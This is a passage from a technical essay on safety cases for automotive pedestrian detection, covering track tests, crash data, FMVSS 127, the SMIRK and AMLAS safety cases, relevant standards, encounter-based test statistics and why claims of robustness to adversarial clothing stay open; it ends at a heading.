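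Their strips were on black cloth, whereas roadworkers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested complete high-visibility outfits of that kind in its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). It used a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3, again at 25 mph with a dummy crossing the road. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy in high-visibility clothing. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so the problem isn't limited to strips on black cloth.

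AAA also found that the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, compared with none in its 2019 test. The two tests used similar procedures, so the improvement is real, even if the exact figures depend on the choice of cars. But AAA's track was flat and had no visible moisture, and Kidd and Spivey varied only lighting and clothing, so neither set of results supports a claim about rain or fog.

### Crashes on public roads

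Crash records cover the weather, clothing and drivers that track tests leave out. A 2022 study by Cicchino, which Kidd and Spivey cite, found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes reported to the police. The study found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. This gap is serious because nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, although some of those crashes happen on roads with street lights.

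An overall reduction can hide such a gap, as an average over corruptions can. If one in five pedestrian crashes (an invented figure) happened on unlit roads and the system prevented none of them, a 27% overall reduction would mean a 34% reduction everywhere else. A safety case whose operational design domain includes unlit roads would need a separate figure for them.

The 27% depends on more than the detector's accuracy, so it doesn't mean that the detector misses 73% of pedestrians. The detector finds many people who were never in danger, because the driver had already seen them. It may also find someone when the car is going too fast to stop. Drivers may react to a warning before the brakes engage, or become less attentive because they trust the system. Crash records combine all of these effects with the quality of the headlights and brakes, so they can show that a system saves lives without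 showing how good its detector is.

Crash records also reveal weaknesses slowly. A manufacturer can learn from them only after people have been hit, and by then its newer cars may have a different detector. A 2022 study that found no benefit on unlit roads is therefore compatible with AAA's improvement to 60% by 2025. Because pedestrian crashes are rare for any one car model, a weakness that affects only people in reflective clothing might not show up in the totals.

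### What the US braking rule requires

Nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have automatic emergency braking under a voluntary commitment, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A vehicle can have this equipment and still fail a pedestrian test at night, so the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a performance standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024.

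Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the rule requires cars to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the system has to intervene for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. This is far more demanding than the IIHS and AAA tests, which are run at 25 mph. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 34 metres to stop from 45 mph and 10 metres from 25 mph, so at the higher speed its detector has to find the pedestrian from more than three times as far away.

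Large manufacturers originally had until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

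The proposal also includes a request for data on braking without cause. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would help a car pass the night tests but cause more of this braking. Tests with a dummy in the road measure only failures to brake. To measure how often the car brakes without cause, testers must drive it long distances on ordinary roads where it has no reason to stop.

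## What published safety cases and standards say about robustness

Test results support a safety case only when an argument connects them to a claim about a particular system. Very few such arguments about pedestrian detection are public. Waymo and Aurora, two US developers of self-driving vehicles, have described the structure of their safety arguments, but outsiders can't check a robustness claim without the test results that support it.

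*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian braking system, which the team believed was the first fully open one of its kind. The team also learned why such documents are rare, as its industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The project went ahead only after the team removed most of the record of who contributed what and added a disclaimer that the system is for simulators only.

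Each public safety case describes in detail what one team could and couldn't demonstrate, but there are too few to tell how carmakers usually argue for safety.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

Gauerhof and colleagues, from the car-parts maker Bosch and the University of York, worked out safety requirements for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They then checked whether an experimental detector trained on the public JAAD dataset met them. The table lists the requirements for the detector itself.

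| Requirement | What the detector must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RQ1 | Find pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away | Log-average miss rate of 29% for people taller than 50 pixels |
| RQ1.1 | Miss a person in no more than one frame in five | Not tested |
| RQ1.2 | Place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position | None reported |
| RQ2 | Perform as required in every situation within the operational design domain (ODD) | Impossible to assess with these data |
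| RQ3 | Perform as required despite defined component failures | Impossible to assess with these data |

The 50 metres in RQ1 come from assuming that a car at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably. At that rate it stops in 3 seconds and covers 25 metres. The other 25 metres give the software 1.5 seconds at full speed to decide whether to brake.

The example car's camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide. With an assumed field of view of 50 degrees, a person 1.75 metres tall appears about 48 pixels tall at 50 metres. The 29% figure excludes everyone shorter than 50 pixels, so it would leave out many of the people that RQ1 is about. For the next size up, 50 to 75 pixels, the log-average miss rate was 47%.

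The detector couldn't be tested against RQ2 and RQ3, the robustness requirements, because the necessary data didn't exist. The ODD was UK roads in daylight with variable weather, but JAAD comes from North America and Eastern Europe, and the images cover only five locations, with most images filmed at one of them. The images contain no low sun, sunset or fog, although the ODD included fog. Gauerhof and colleagues also looked for people with umbrellas or waterproof jackets, whom they considered important in the British climate, and found none. The data on lens wear that RQ3 requires were also missing.

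They suggest filling some of these gaps with computer-generated weather, which would at least give the team something to test.

No requirement mentions an attacker. Gauerhof and colleagues note that they didn't test the detector with adversarial attacks, but they do so while assessing whether the data include the effects of component failures. This is an odd place for the note, since a patterned shirt can fool the detector even when the camera works perfectly. RQ2 would be a better fit because the ODD, read literally, includes a person in adversarial clothing on a British street in daylight.

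### A better score in the snow

JAAD contains some images with snow, and the detector mostly did better on them. The table gives log-average miss rates for unoccluded pedestrians.

| Height in the image | All images | Snow images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 pixels | 46.8% | 39.3% |
| 75 to 100 pixels | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| 100 to 200 pixels | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| 200 to 400 pixels | 7.5% | 4.4% |

Gauerhof and colleagues also give figures for partly and mostly hidden people. Across all the groups that appear in both sets, the miss rate was lower on the snow images in 10 of 14 comparisons.

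This table isn't enough to support the goal "the detector is robust to snow", because the snow was all on the ground. Falling snow hides people and sticks to the windscreen. Snow on the ground does neither, and it may even make a person in dark clothes easier to see. With so few locations, the snow images may also show an easier street. Gauerhof and colleagues don't give the number of people in each group, so readers can't tell which differences are due to chance.

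The table supports at most the claim that snow on the ground didn't raise the miss rate for most sizes of pedestrian in these recordings. Gauerhof and colleagues draw no stronger conclusion, and they point out that the recordings don't include falling snow.

### A braking system that exists only in a simulator

SMIRK, developed by Borg and colleagues, is an open-source emergency braking system for a simulated car. A simulated radar looks for objects that the car would hit within 4 seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a component called the safety cage checks whether the object resembles the training images, and the car brakes only if it does.

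The safety cage uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction is less accurate for unfamiliar objects, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in training. Borg and colleagues added the cage to stop the car from braking for cones and boxes. They judged that a driver can often step in when the system misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to react when the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

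SMIRK has four robustness requirements, which apply to pedestrians within 50 metres:

- The system performs as required in all situations within the ODD.
- It identifies pedestrians in any upright pose.
- It identifies them whatever their size.
- It identifies them whatever their appearance.

The first comes from Gauerhof and colleagues, who couldn't assess it. Borg and colleagues could assess it because they limited the operational design domain (ODD) to a simple country road through green fields, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. "All situations" therefore excludes rain, fog, darkness and scratched lenses.

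Limiting a safety case to ideal conditions is a legitimate way to make its claims supportable, though a carmaker that wants to sell cars in Britain can't exclude rain so easily. Borg and colleagues say openly that they chose ideal conditions so that they could finish the safety case, and the result was still a large document with 34 separate items of evidence.

### Results by pose, size and appearance

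Borg and colleagues kept three simulated people out of training and used them for the final test: a businesswoman, a male construction worker and a child. Engineers who had not developed the detector ran it on about 203,000 images of these three people. The table gives the share of images in which the system missed the person, at its fixed confidence threshold of 0.448.

| Group | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
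|---|---|---|
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Businesswoman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Borg and colleagues checked children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that the detector's results for them were within every limit. Almost all the children it missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements.

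The results for the construction worker should have been checked in the same way. The detector missed him in 54 images on its own and in 2,600 with the safety cage. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, where the requirements allow the system to miss at most 7%. The system passed because its overall miss rate at that range was 3.2%.

But the overall figure is an average over three people, one of them a construction worker. The published counts imply that he appears within 50 metres in about 29,000 images and that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them. If the limit has to hold whatever the person's appearance, as the fourth robustness requirement suggests, SMIRK doesn't meet it for construction workers.

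The tests don't reveal why the cage rejected him. It had never seen a construction worker in training, but it hadn't seen the businesswoman or the child either. The case does show that a component designed to prevent false alarms can make a system less robust to unusual clothing. On the final test images, the cage removed 307 false positives within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses, or nine misses for each false positive. (That ratio depends on the mix of images, of which 97% showed a pedestrian.)

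A single rejection also matters more in SMIRK than a single miss does in most systems. A tracker can tolerate scattered misses, but once SMIRK's cage has rejected an object in one frame, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever the later frames contain.

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. They selected these from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25, and the car avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second in one case and barely slowed from 16 in the other.

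The car never braked in 13 further scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes. Repeats at slightly different speeds and distances were also successful.

Four of the pedestrian scenarios involved the construction worker, and the car stopped in time in all four and in their four repeats. This is reassuring but too little evidence to settle the question raised by the image test. If the eight runs were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above 31%.

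### Why security had low priority in SMIRK

Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, for example when a detector performs badly in fog. Borg and colleagues explain that SOTIF covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks, so they gave security a low priority and tested no patches. They see good reasons to consider safety and security together, and plan to use SMIRK for research on attacks.

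This is an honest account of what they left out, and it shows how much the meaning of a requirement depends on scope. Under the fourth robustness requirement, the system must identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", and a reader who had not seen the remark about SOTIF could easily think that this includes a person in adversarial clothing.

An attacker could hide from SMIRK by wearing a pattern that lowers the detector's score, as in the published attacks, or one that leaves the score alone but looks so strange that the safety cage rejects the wearer. Nobody has reported testing the second method on SMIRK, but the construction worker's results suggest that it wouldn't require much optimisation.

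### How AMLAS turns robustness into requirements

SMIRK's safety case follows a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York developed. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. Define what the machine-learning component has to do for the whole system to be safe.
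2. Translate this into requirements on performance and robustness.
3. Collect data that reflect those requirements.
4. Train the model and select a version.
5. Have independent testers verify it on data that its developers haven't used.
6. Install it in the system, test it again and monitor it in use.

Each stage comes with a template in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the team fills in with its own claims and evidence.

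Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for stop signs. The car needs it to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They translate this, together with limits on false alarms and position errors, into a minimum mean average precision (the AP averaged over classes) of 0.90. The robustness requirement then says that the detector must reach the same score under all of these conditions:

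| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

The table lists the conditions to test, and the required score is absolute. But "medium fog" still needs to be defined by a visibility in metres.

The metric is a weaker part of the example. AP doesn't depend on the threshold in use, so a detector could meet the robustness requirement and still find fewer than 95% of signs in fog. Paterson and colleagues require the team to justify its choice of metric, and they list how to define precise metrics among the method's open questions.

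The table also requires a lot of data. Paterson and colleagues ask for data on every viable combination of features, and the six rows allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, combinations, though some won't occur. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for a combination is at most 5%, a carmaker would need to test at least 59 independent examples of it with no misses, or about 102,000 examples for all 1,728. A table for pedestrians would need more rows, because their clothes and poses make them vary far more than stop signs do.

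Testers have to concentrate on the combinations of conditions that matter. Paterson and colleagues recommend that the final test data over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Such data are useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how often they happen on the road.

The example also includes a search for the detector's limit in fog. Testers increase the artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90, which in the illustration happens at a fog level of 0.5. If normal driving never involves more fog than that, the team can argue that it has met the requirement, but it first has to know what density of real fog a level of 0.5 represents.

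Mathematical verification can sometimes prove that no fog effect below a given level changes a network's output on a particular test image. Paterson and colleagues caution that these methods don't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry, and that a proof about tiny pixel changes can be irrelevant to safety.

The table doesn't include attacks. AMLAS allows a team to add a row for printed patches, with sizes and distances. But the method starts from safety requirements that others have already derived for the whole vehicle, and its top-level template includes the assumption that those requirements are correct. If the vehicle's hazard analysis left out attackers, no requirement covers patches, so nobody collects images of them or tests the detector against them. The finished diagram can still look complete, because every goal in it has evidence.

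### What the TIGARS project said about attacks

Attacks do appear in the work of TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project on self-driving vehicles. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, asked whether mathematical proofs of robustness could support a safety case. Most such proofs at the time concerned pointwise robustness. A network f is robust at an image x if

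f(y) = f(x) for every image y within a distance η of x

For example, η could allow each pixel to become slightly lighter or darker. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that they could see no safety claim for which this property provides evidence. They had several reasons:

- The property covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen images, and nobody can list every image that a car will meet.
- Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of what people notice. Two images equally far from the original can look almost identical to it or obviously different.
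- Real attackers have no need to make invisible changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply cover it.

The last point is the strongest for pedestrian detection. Every garment that fooled a detector in the published experiments was plainly visible, so a proof of robustness to invisible noise does not cover attacks like a brightly patterned coat.

The objections are weaker against patch certificates developed after 2020. ObjectSeeker's proof, for instance, allows any pattern within the patch, so it holds whether or not people can see the patch. Its certificates still apply to individual test images, but an engineer can use a random sample of images to estimate what share of all pedestrians the proof would cover. The low certified recall for patches on the object is now a bigger obstacle than the logic of the proof.

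Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a hazard analysis that takes security into account from the start, with a review whenever a safety-related component changes or someone discovers a new threat. For a pedestrian detector, an adversarial patch pattern appearing online would be a reason to reopen the analysis. They also recommend using different kinds of sensors and software to reduce reliance on any one machine-learning component, but warn against assuming that these fail independently.

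### How the standards divide the work

A carmaker has to combine several documents, each of which covers part of the problem.

| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems |
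| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of vehicles and their makers with regard to cybersecurity |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in production road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products |

For natural disturbances, the division between ISO 26262 and SOTIF is fairly clear. A scratched lens or a failing pixel can start as a component fault under ISO 26262, while poor detection in fog is a SOTIF problem. Under SOTIF, a team works to reduce the risk from known hazardous conditions and to search for unknown ones. Fog recordings and artificially corrupted images can help with both tasks.

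ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, and UN Regulation 155 cover deliberate attacks. The standard describes how to manage cybersecurity risks from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. The regulation is legally binding in the European Union and other places that apply it. There, a manufacturer needs an approved system for managing these risks before it can get a new vehicle type approved. Neither prescribes a test in which a pedestrian wearing adversarial clothing walks in front of the car.

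ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the newest of the six. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish more quickly than a full standard. Its stated scope is the risk of undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements in the vehicle, including their interactions with AI outside it. It describes properties that a team can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk, but ISO says it doesn't cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail. A carmaker therefore still has to choose its own miss-rate limits and tests. ISO has listed the document as due for revision (stage 90.92) since 10 February 2026.

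The US safety organisation UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. Shortly before that, the second part of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) described the draft as comprehensive guidance for the repeatable assessment of safety cases throughout a system's life. The standard is for products that operate without a human driver's supervision, so it suits a driverless taxi better than an emergency braking system like SMIRK. Because it focuses on the whole safety case, it is well suited to checking whether the arguments about faults, fog and attackers are consistent with each other.

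### Where a patch on a shirt belongs

SOTIF excludes attacks, and whether a failure counts as an attack depends on intent, which the car can't detect. Suppose two people cross the road in identical jackets with a pattern that hides them from the car's detector. One bought the jacket to defeat cameras, and the other just liked the colours. The detector fails in the same way for both, but the first case is an attack and goes to the security engineers, while the second is a SOTIF problem because the detector isn't good enough to find an ordinary pedestrian.

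A SOTIF team therefore can't dismiss such clothing entirely. If shops start to sell it, some people will wear it without thinking about cars, and detectors will have to handle it like any other clothing. The reflective strips that Kidd and Spivey tested already belong in this category. ISO/PAS 8800's scope statement also covers both jackets, because it describes errors in the AI's output, and a missed pedestrian is an error whatever the cause.

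The security documents could cover someone who deliberately wears an adversarial patch, but only if a team reads them broadly. UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A jacket printed with a patch doesn't connect to the car, change its software or send it a false message. It reflects light into a camera that works as intended, so a security engineer who thinks mainly of networks and software updates might not list it as a threat. On a broader reading, it is a security problem because the wearer is feeding hostile input to an electronic system through its camera to defeat a safety function.

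Once a team has listed a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern as a threat, it can use ISO/SAE 21434 to assess that threat. The engineers describe the possible harm and how an attacker could cause it, then rate how feasible the attack is. One common approach is to consider the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment that the attacker needs. Designing a new pattern takes far more of these than printing a published one, so the team has to assess the two separately.

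The standards make it easy for a company to leave adversarial clothing out of both its safety and security work, though this gap is avoidable. The safety team can correctly say that SOTIF excludes attacks, and the security team can say, less convincingly, that clothing isn't a cyber threat. In SMIRK, the SOTIF exclusion was enough to give security a low priority, and no separate security case addressed attacks. The joint hazard analysis that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend would at least make both teams discuss adversarial clothing together.

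In a GSN diagram, the handover between the teams should appear as an away goal that refers to the Security module, such as "the detector meets its miss-rate limit against printed patterns up to 40 centimetres wide". An assessor can then check that module for the threat model and the tests. If the module covers only networks and software, the argument supporting the away goal is missing.

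## Which robustness claims testing can support and why the adversarial one stays open

Tests can support narrow goals that each name a disturbance, a range and a limit, but no test can show that a pedestrian detector copes with everything it might meet. The table lists six of these narrow goals for an imaginary city car, with invented numbers.

| Sub-goal | Evidence | Assumptions | Remaining doubt |
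|---|---|---|---|
| **Weather:** in fog with a visibility of 100 to 500 m, the detector misses at most 5% of unobstructed pedestrians within 22 m | Encounters recorded in real fog, with separate counts for light and dense fog | The recordings resemble fog on the car's routes, and the annotators found everyone | People whom both the annotators and the detector missed |
| **No sudden collapse:** up to 12 pixels of motion blur and the sensor's highest rated noise, no small step in strength raises the miss rate by more than 2 percentage points | Filtered images at closely spaced strengths | The filters reproduce this camera's blur and noise | Blur, noise and fog together |
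| **Leaving the ODD:** when visibility falls below 100 m, the car slows to walking pace within 5 seconds | Drives with a separate visibility meter on board | The car can estimate visibility by day and by night | Fog banks that begin abruptly |
| **Clothing:** at 25 mph, the car stops for an adult in any of ten listed outfits, including reflective strips, at three light levels | Track tests with dummies | The dummy resembles a person to every sensor | Outfits that aren't on the list |
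| **Known patterns:** a new detector version misses wearers of 20 named printed patterns at most 2 percentage points more often than the old version | Both versions run on the same recordings | The recordings cover the distances at which the car has to brake | Every other pattern |
| **Certificate:** for at least 30% of nearby pedestrians, no single printed patch up to 40 cm square can hide them | Certified recall on a random sample of pedestrians | There is only one patch, and the car runs the software that the proof covers | The other 70%, and patterned clothing |

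Each row is a small version of what Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls a safety contract. For every input i, with assumptions A and guarantee G:

if A(i) is true, then G(i, output for i) is true

Nobody can check this for every possible image, so Burton states the requirement as a probability. Among the inputs that meet the assumptions, weighted by how often they occur in the operational design domain (ODD), a large enough share must meet the guarantee. He adds that nobody fully knows those frequencies for something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

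The blur limit in the table comes from the camera. When a car turns, the blur in pixels is roughly the focal length in pixels times the turning speed in radians per second times the exposure time in seconds. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels. If the car turns at 20 degrees (0.35 radians) per second and the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds, the blur is 1,660 × 0.35 × 0.02, or about 12 pixels. An engineer can justify that figure from the camera and the car's motion, which isn't possible with a label like "severity 3". The tested strengths also have to be close together, because a tester can't see a collapse between two widely spaced settings.

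To meet the goal about leaving the ODD, the car needs an environment monitor, as the TIGARS project calls it. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* asks whether engineers can describe a region that is safe, still useful and easier to assure than the network itself, and whether the car can detect that it has left the region and recover. A visibility limit of 100 metres is easy to describe but hard to detect, since Taylor and colleagues couldn't isolate fog from the camera image alone. Burton mentions a gentler measure, driving more slowly in bad weather. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so the detector can find people later, when they look larger and the fog hides less of them.

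The goal about known patterns needs a tolerance, because small differences between versions may be due to chance. If the old version misses 10 of 100 wearers and the new one misses 14 of 100 others, the difference of 4 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 4.6. Running both versions on the same recordings removes the variation between wearers. The result can usefully show that an update hasn't brought back a known weakness, but it provides no evidence about unpublished patterns.

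### Assumptions that a reader can overlook

A missing assumption is hard to spot just by reading a diagram. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) showed this in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* with a small Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) argument about boxes that are too small. If a box covers only part of a pedestrian, a car that treats everything outside the box as free space could hit the uncovered part. They therefore enlarged every box by the largest factor needed to cover the labelled boxes in the training images, which in their illustration was 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height.

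Two statements supported the goal that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian: that the enlarged boxes cover all the labelled boxes in the training data, and that the training data faithfully represent the ODD. When Cheng and colleagues translated this argument into formal logic, they couldn't prove the goal. The argument didn't state that the labelled box covers the actual pedestrian. They also had to add the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

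This is a problem for methods that calculate the confidence in a goal from the confidence in the statements below it. An assessor who was 100% sure of both original statements might report 100% confidence in the goal, even though the goal didn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a figure is at best an upper limit.

Their statement about the training data also implicitly rules out attackers. In its formal version, anything true of the detector on every training image must also be true on every image in the ODD. If the training images contain no adversarial clothing, one person wearing an effective adversarial pattern is enough to make the statement false.

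### Counting encounters instead of frames

The evidence for the weather and clothing goals should consist of encounters rather than frames. An encounter begins when a person comes close enough that the car may have to brake, and it counts as a failure if the detector misses the person for too long. Burton gives a criterion of this kind, which requires the detector, within any sequence of N images, to find each pedestrian in the critical range reliably and accurately enough to avoid a collision.

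Suppose N is six and the detector's frame miss rate is 5%. If its errors are scattered at random, the chance that it misses a person in six frames in a row is 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million. But the frame miss rate would also be 5% if the detector found the same 19 of 20 people in every frame and always missed the twentieth. In that case, 5% of encounters would fail.

If a detector passes n independent encounters without a failure, the 95% upper limit p on its failure rate satisfies

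(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n. With 300 encounters, the limit is about 1%. With 300 frames of one encounter, n is 1 and the limit is 95%, so the test provides almost no evidence about other people.

Ten encounters of 30 frames each fall in between. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same encounter. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the limit is about 14%. But a test with no misses provides no data for estimating ρ. Counting each encounter as a single observation is more cautious and gives a limit of 26%.

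Testers also need to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. These are the numbers of independent encounters that support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

If a team plans 299 encounters, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, it has given the detector two chances to pass, so the real confidence in the result is below 95%.

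The same thing happens when a safety case contains several limits. If it has one for each of six kinds of weather, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 30%. To be 95% confident in all six together, the team can set each at about 99.2% confidence. For a limit of 1%, that takes 477 failure-free encounters in each kind of weather, or 2,862 in total.

Even separate encounters may not be independent. Three hundred people who cross the road on one foggy morning share the same fog, the same low sun and probably the same few streets. A claim about fog in general needs data from many foggy mornings, and the number of mornings can matter more than the number of people.

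### Adding robustness evidence and frequency of use

A carmaker usually knows more about its detector than the result of one test. In their 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues use robustness evidence to form an initial belief about the failure rate, then update that belief as the detector operates without failures.

They illustrate the initial belief with a line on which every point is a possible input. For each of several tested points, a verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same within a small distance. If the answers at those points are correct, the proven stretches cover all but a share ε of the line, and all inputs are equally likely, then the failure rate is at most ε. Because the tool might have a bug and two neighbouring images might have different correct answers, an assessor has only confidence θ in this limit.

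Many prior beliefs fit those two numbers, and Zhao and colleagues use the most pessimistic one. They call this conservative Bayesian inference. If p is a less strict limit than ε, n failure-free encounters give

confidence that the failure rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1% needs 83 failure-free encounters to become 95% confident that it is at most 1%. That is far fewer than 299, though the comparison is loose because the 299 figure isn't based on a prior belief. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 326. Robustness evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but only if the assessor has good reasons for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues call justifying such a number an open challenge.

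Their example treats all inputs as equally likely, which isn't true of driving. A follow-up by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, takes the frequencies into account:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from data how often an input falls into each cell.
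3. Try random inputs in each cell and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its frequency and add up the results.

failure rate = Σ (frequency of cell i × failure rate in cell i)

The method also tracks the uncertainty in both factors, so the final figure comes with an upper limit at a stated confidence level.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). A third dimension would bring the number to 15.6 million, and a camera image has millions of dimensions. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would have to use much coarser cells, such as "dense fog, street lighting, 10 to 20 metres". Inputs within such a cell vary widely, so the detector can have a low failure rate there and still always miss a particular group of people.

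For cells without any data, the method treats the network's majority output as correct, on the assumption that the network does better than chance in every cell. That assumption could fail for unfamiliar clothing. If a network almost always outputs "no person" for people in a certain coat, the method would count those outputs as correct.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of robustness in the 2021 paper. One is whether any input in a region fools the network, and the other is how likely such an input is. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

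| Cell | Frequency | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog, ordinary clothes | 97.9999% | 1% | 0.979999% |
| Fog, ordinary clothes | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| A printed pattern that always works | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.0001% |

The overall failure rate is about 1.18% with or without the last row, so that row would hardly change a reliability claim. But it disproves the claim that no pattern hides a pedestrian.

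### Why tests don't close the adversarial goal

The two kinds of claim have different mathematical forms:

claim about corruptions: average miss rate over the conditions, weighted by frequency ≤ limit

claim about attacks: highest miss rate over all patterns in the threat model ≤ limit

The case for leaving a broad claim about attacks open has five premises:

1. **A random sample can limit an average but not a maximum.** Suppose that testers try 300 random patterns and none of them works. They can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all patterns work. If there are a trillion possible patterns, that still allows ten billion working ones, and an attacker needs only one.
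2. **A failed search for an attack doesn't limit the maximum either.** As with the printed T-shirts, a better pattern may succeed where an earlier one mostly failed. Only a successful search settles the matter, by refuting the claim.
3. **Proofs do limit the maximum, but they cover too little.** With the patch on the object itself, ObjectSeeker certified only about a tenth of the objects in its images from a car, and patterned clothing leaves such proofs even less to work with.
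4. **Nobody has agreed on what the attacker can do.** Allowing larger patterns can only raise the maximum, so the same detector may meet the claim for a chest patch and fail it for a coat.
5. **Nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks from the road.** Suppose that a fleet records ten million encounters without an adversarial pattern. If the future resembled the past, the rate would be below about three in ten million at 95% confidence, but a new pattern online could change it within a week. The records may also be incomplete, because a car that fails to detect the wearer may not log an encounter.

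Together, these premises mean that a safety team cannot show that the worst pattern is harmless or rare enough to ignore. The team can still support narrower claims about known patterns and certified patches.

The premises about sampling and searching are matters of logic, so better tests won't change them. But proofs could improve, and regulators or carmakers could agree on which attacker to defend against. As a starting point, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) recommends that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in a security context give at least one convincing example of a real situation where those rules apply.

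For pedestrian detection, the right rules for an attack depend on the attacker's motive. Someone who wants to stage a collision for an insurance payout needs the pattern to work once, on one street, and might not mind wearing a garish coat. Causing many collisions would require a pattern that other people are willing to wear. A size limit of 40 by 40 centimetres fits neither case very well. Researchers may have chosen such sizes because they are convenient to test.

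### Objections to leaving the goal open

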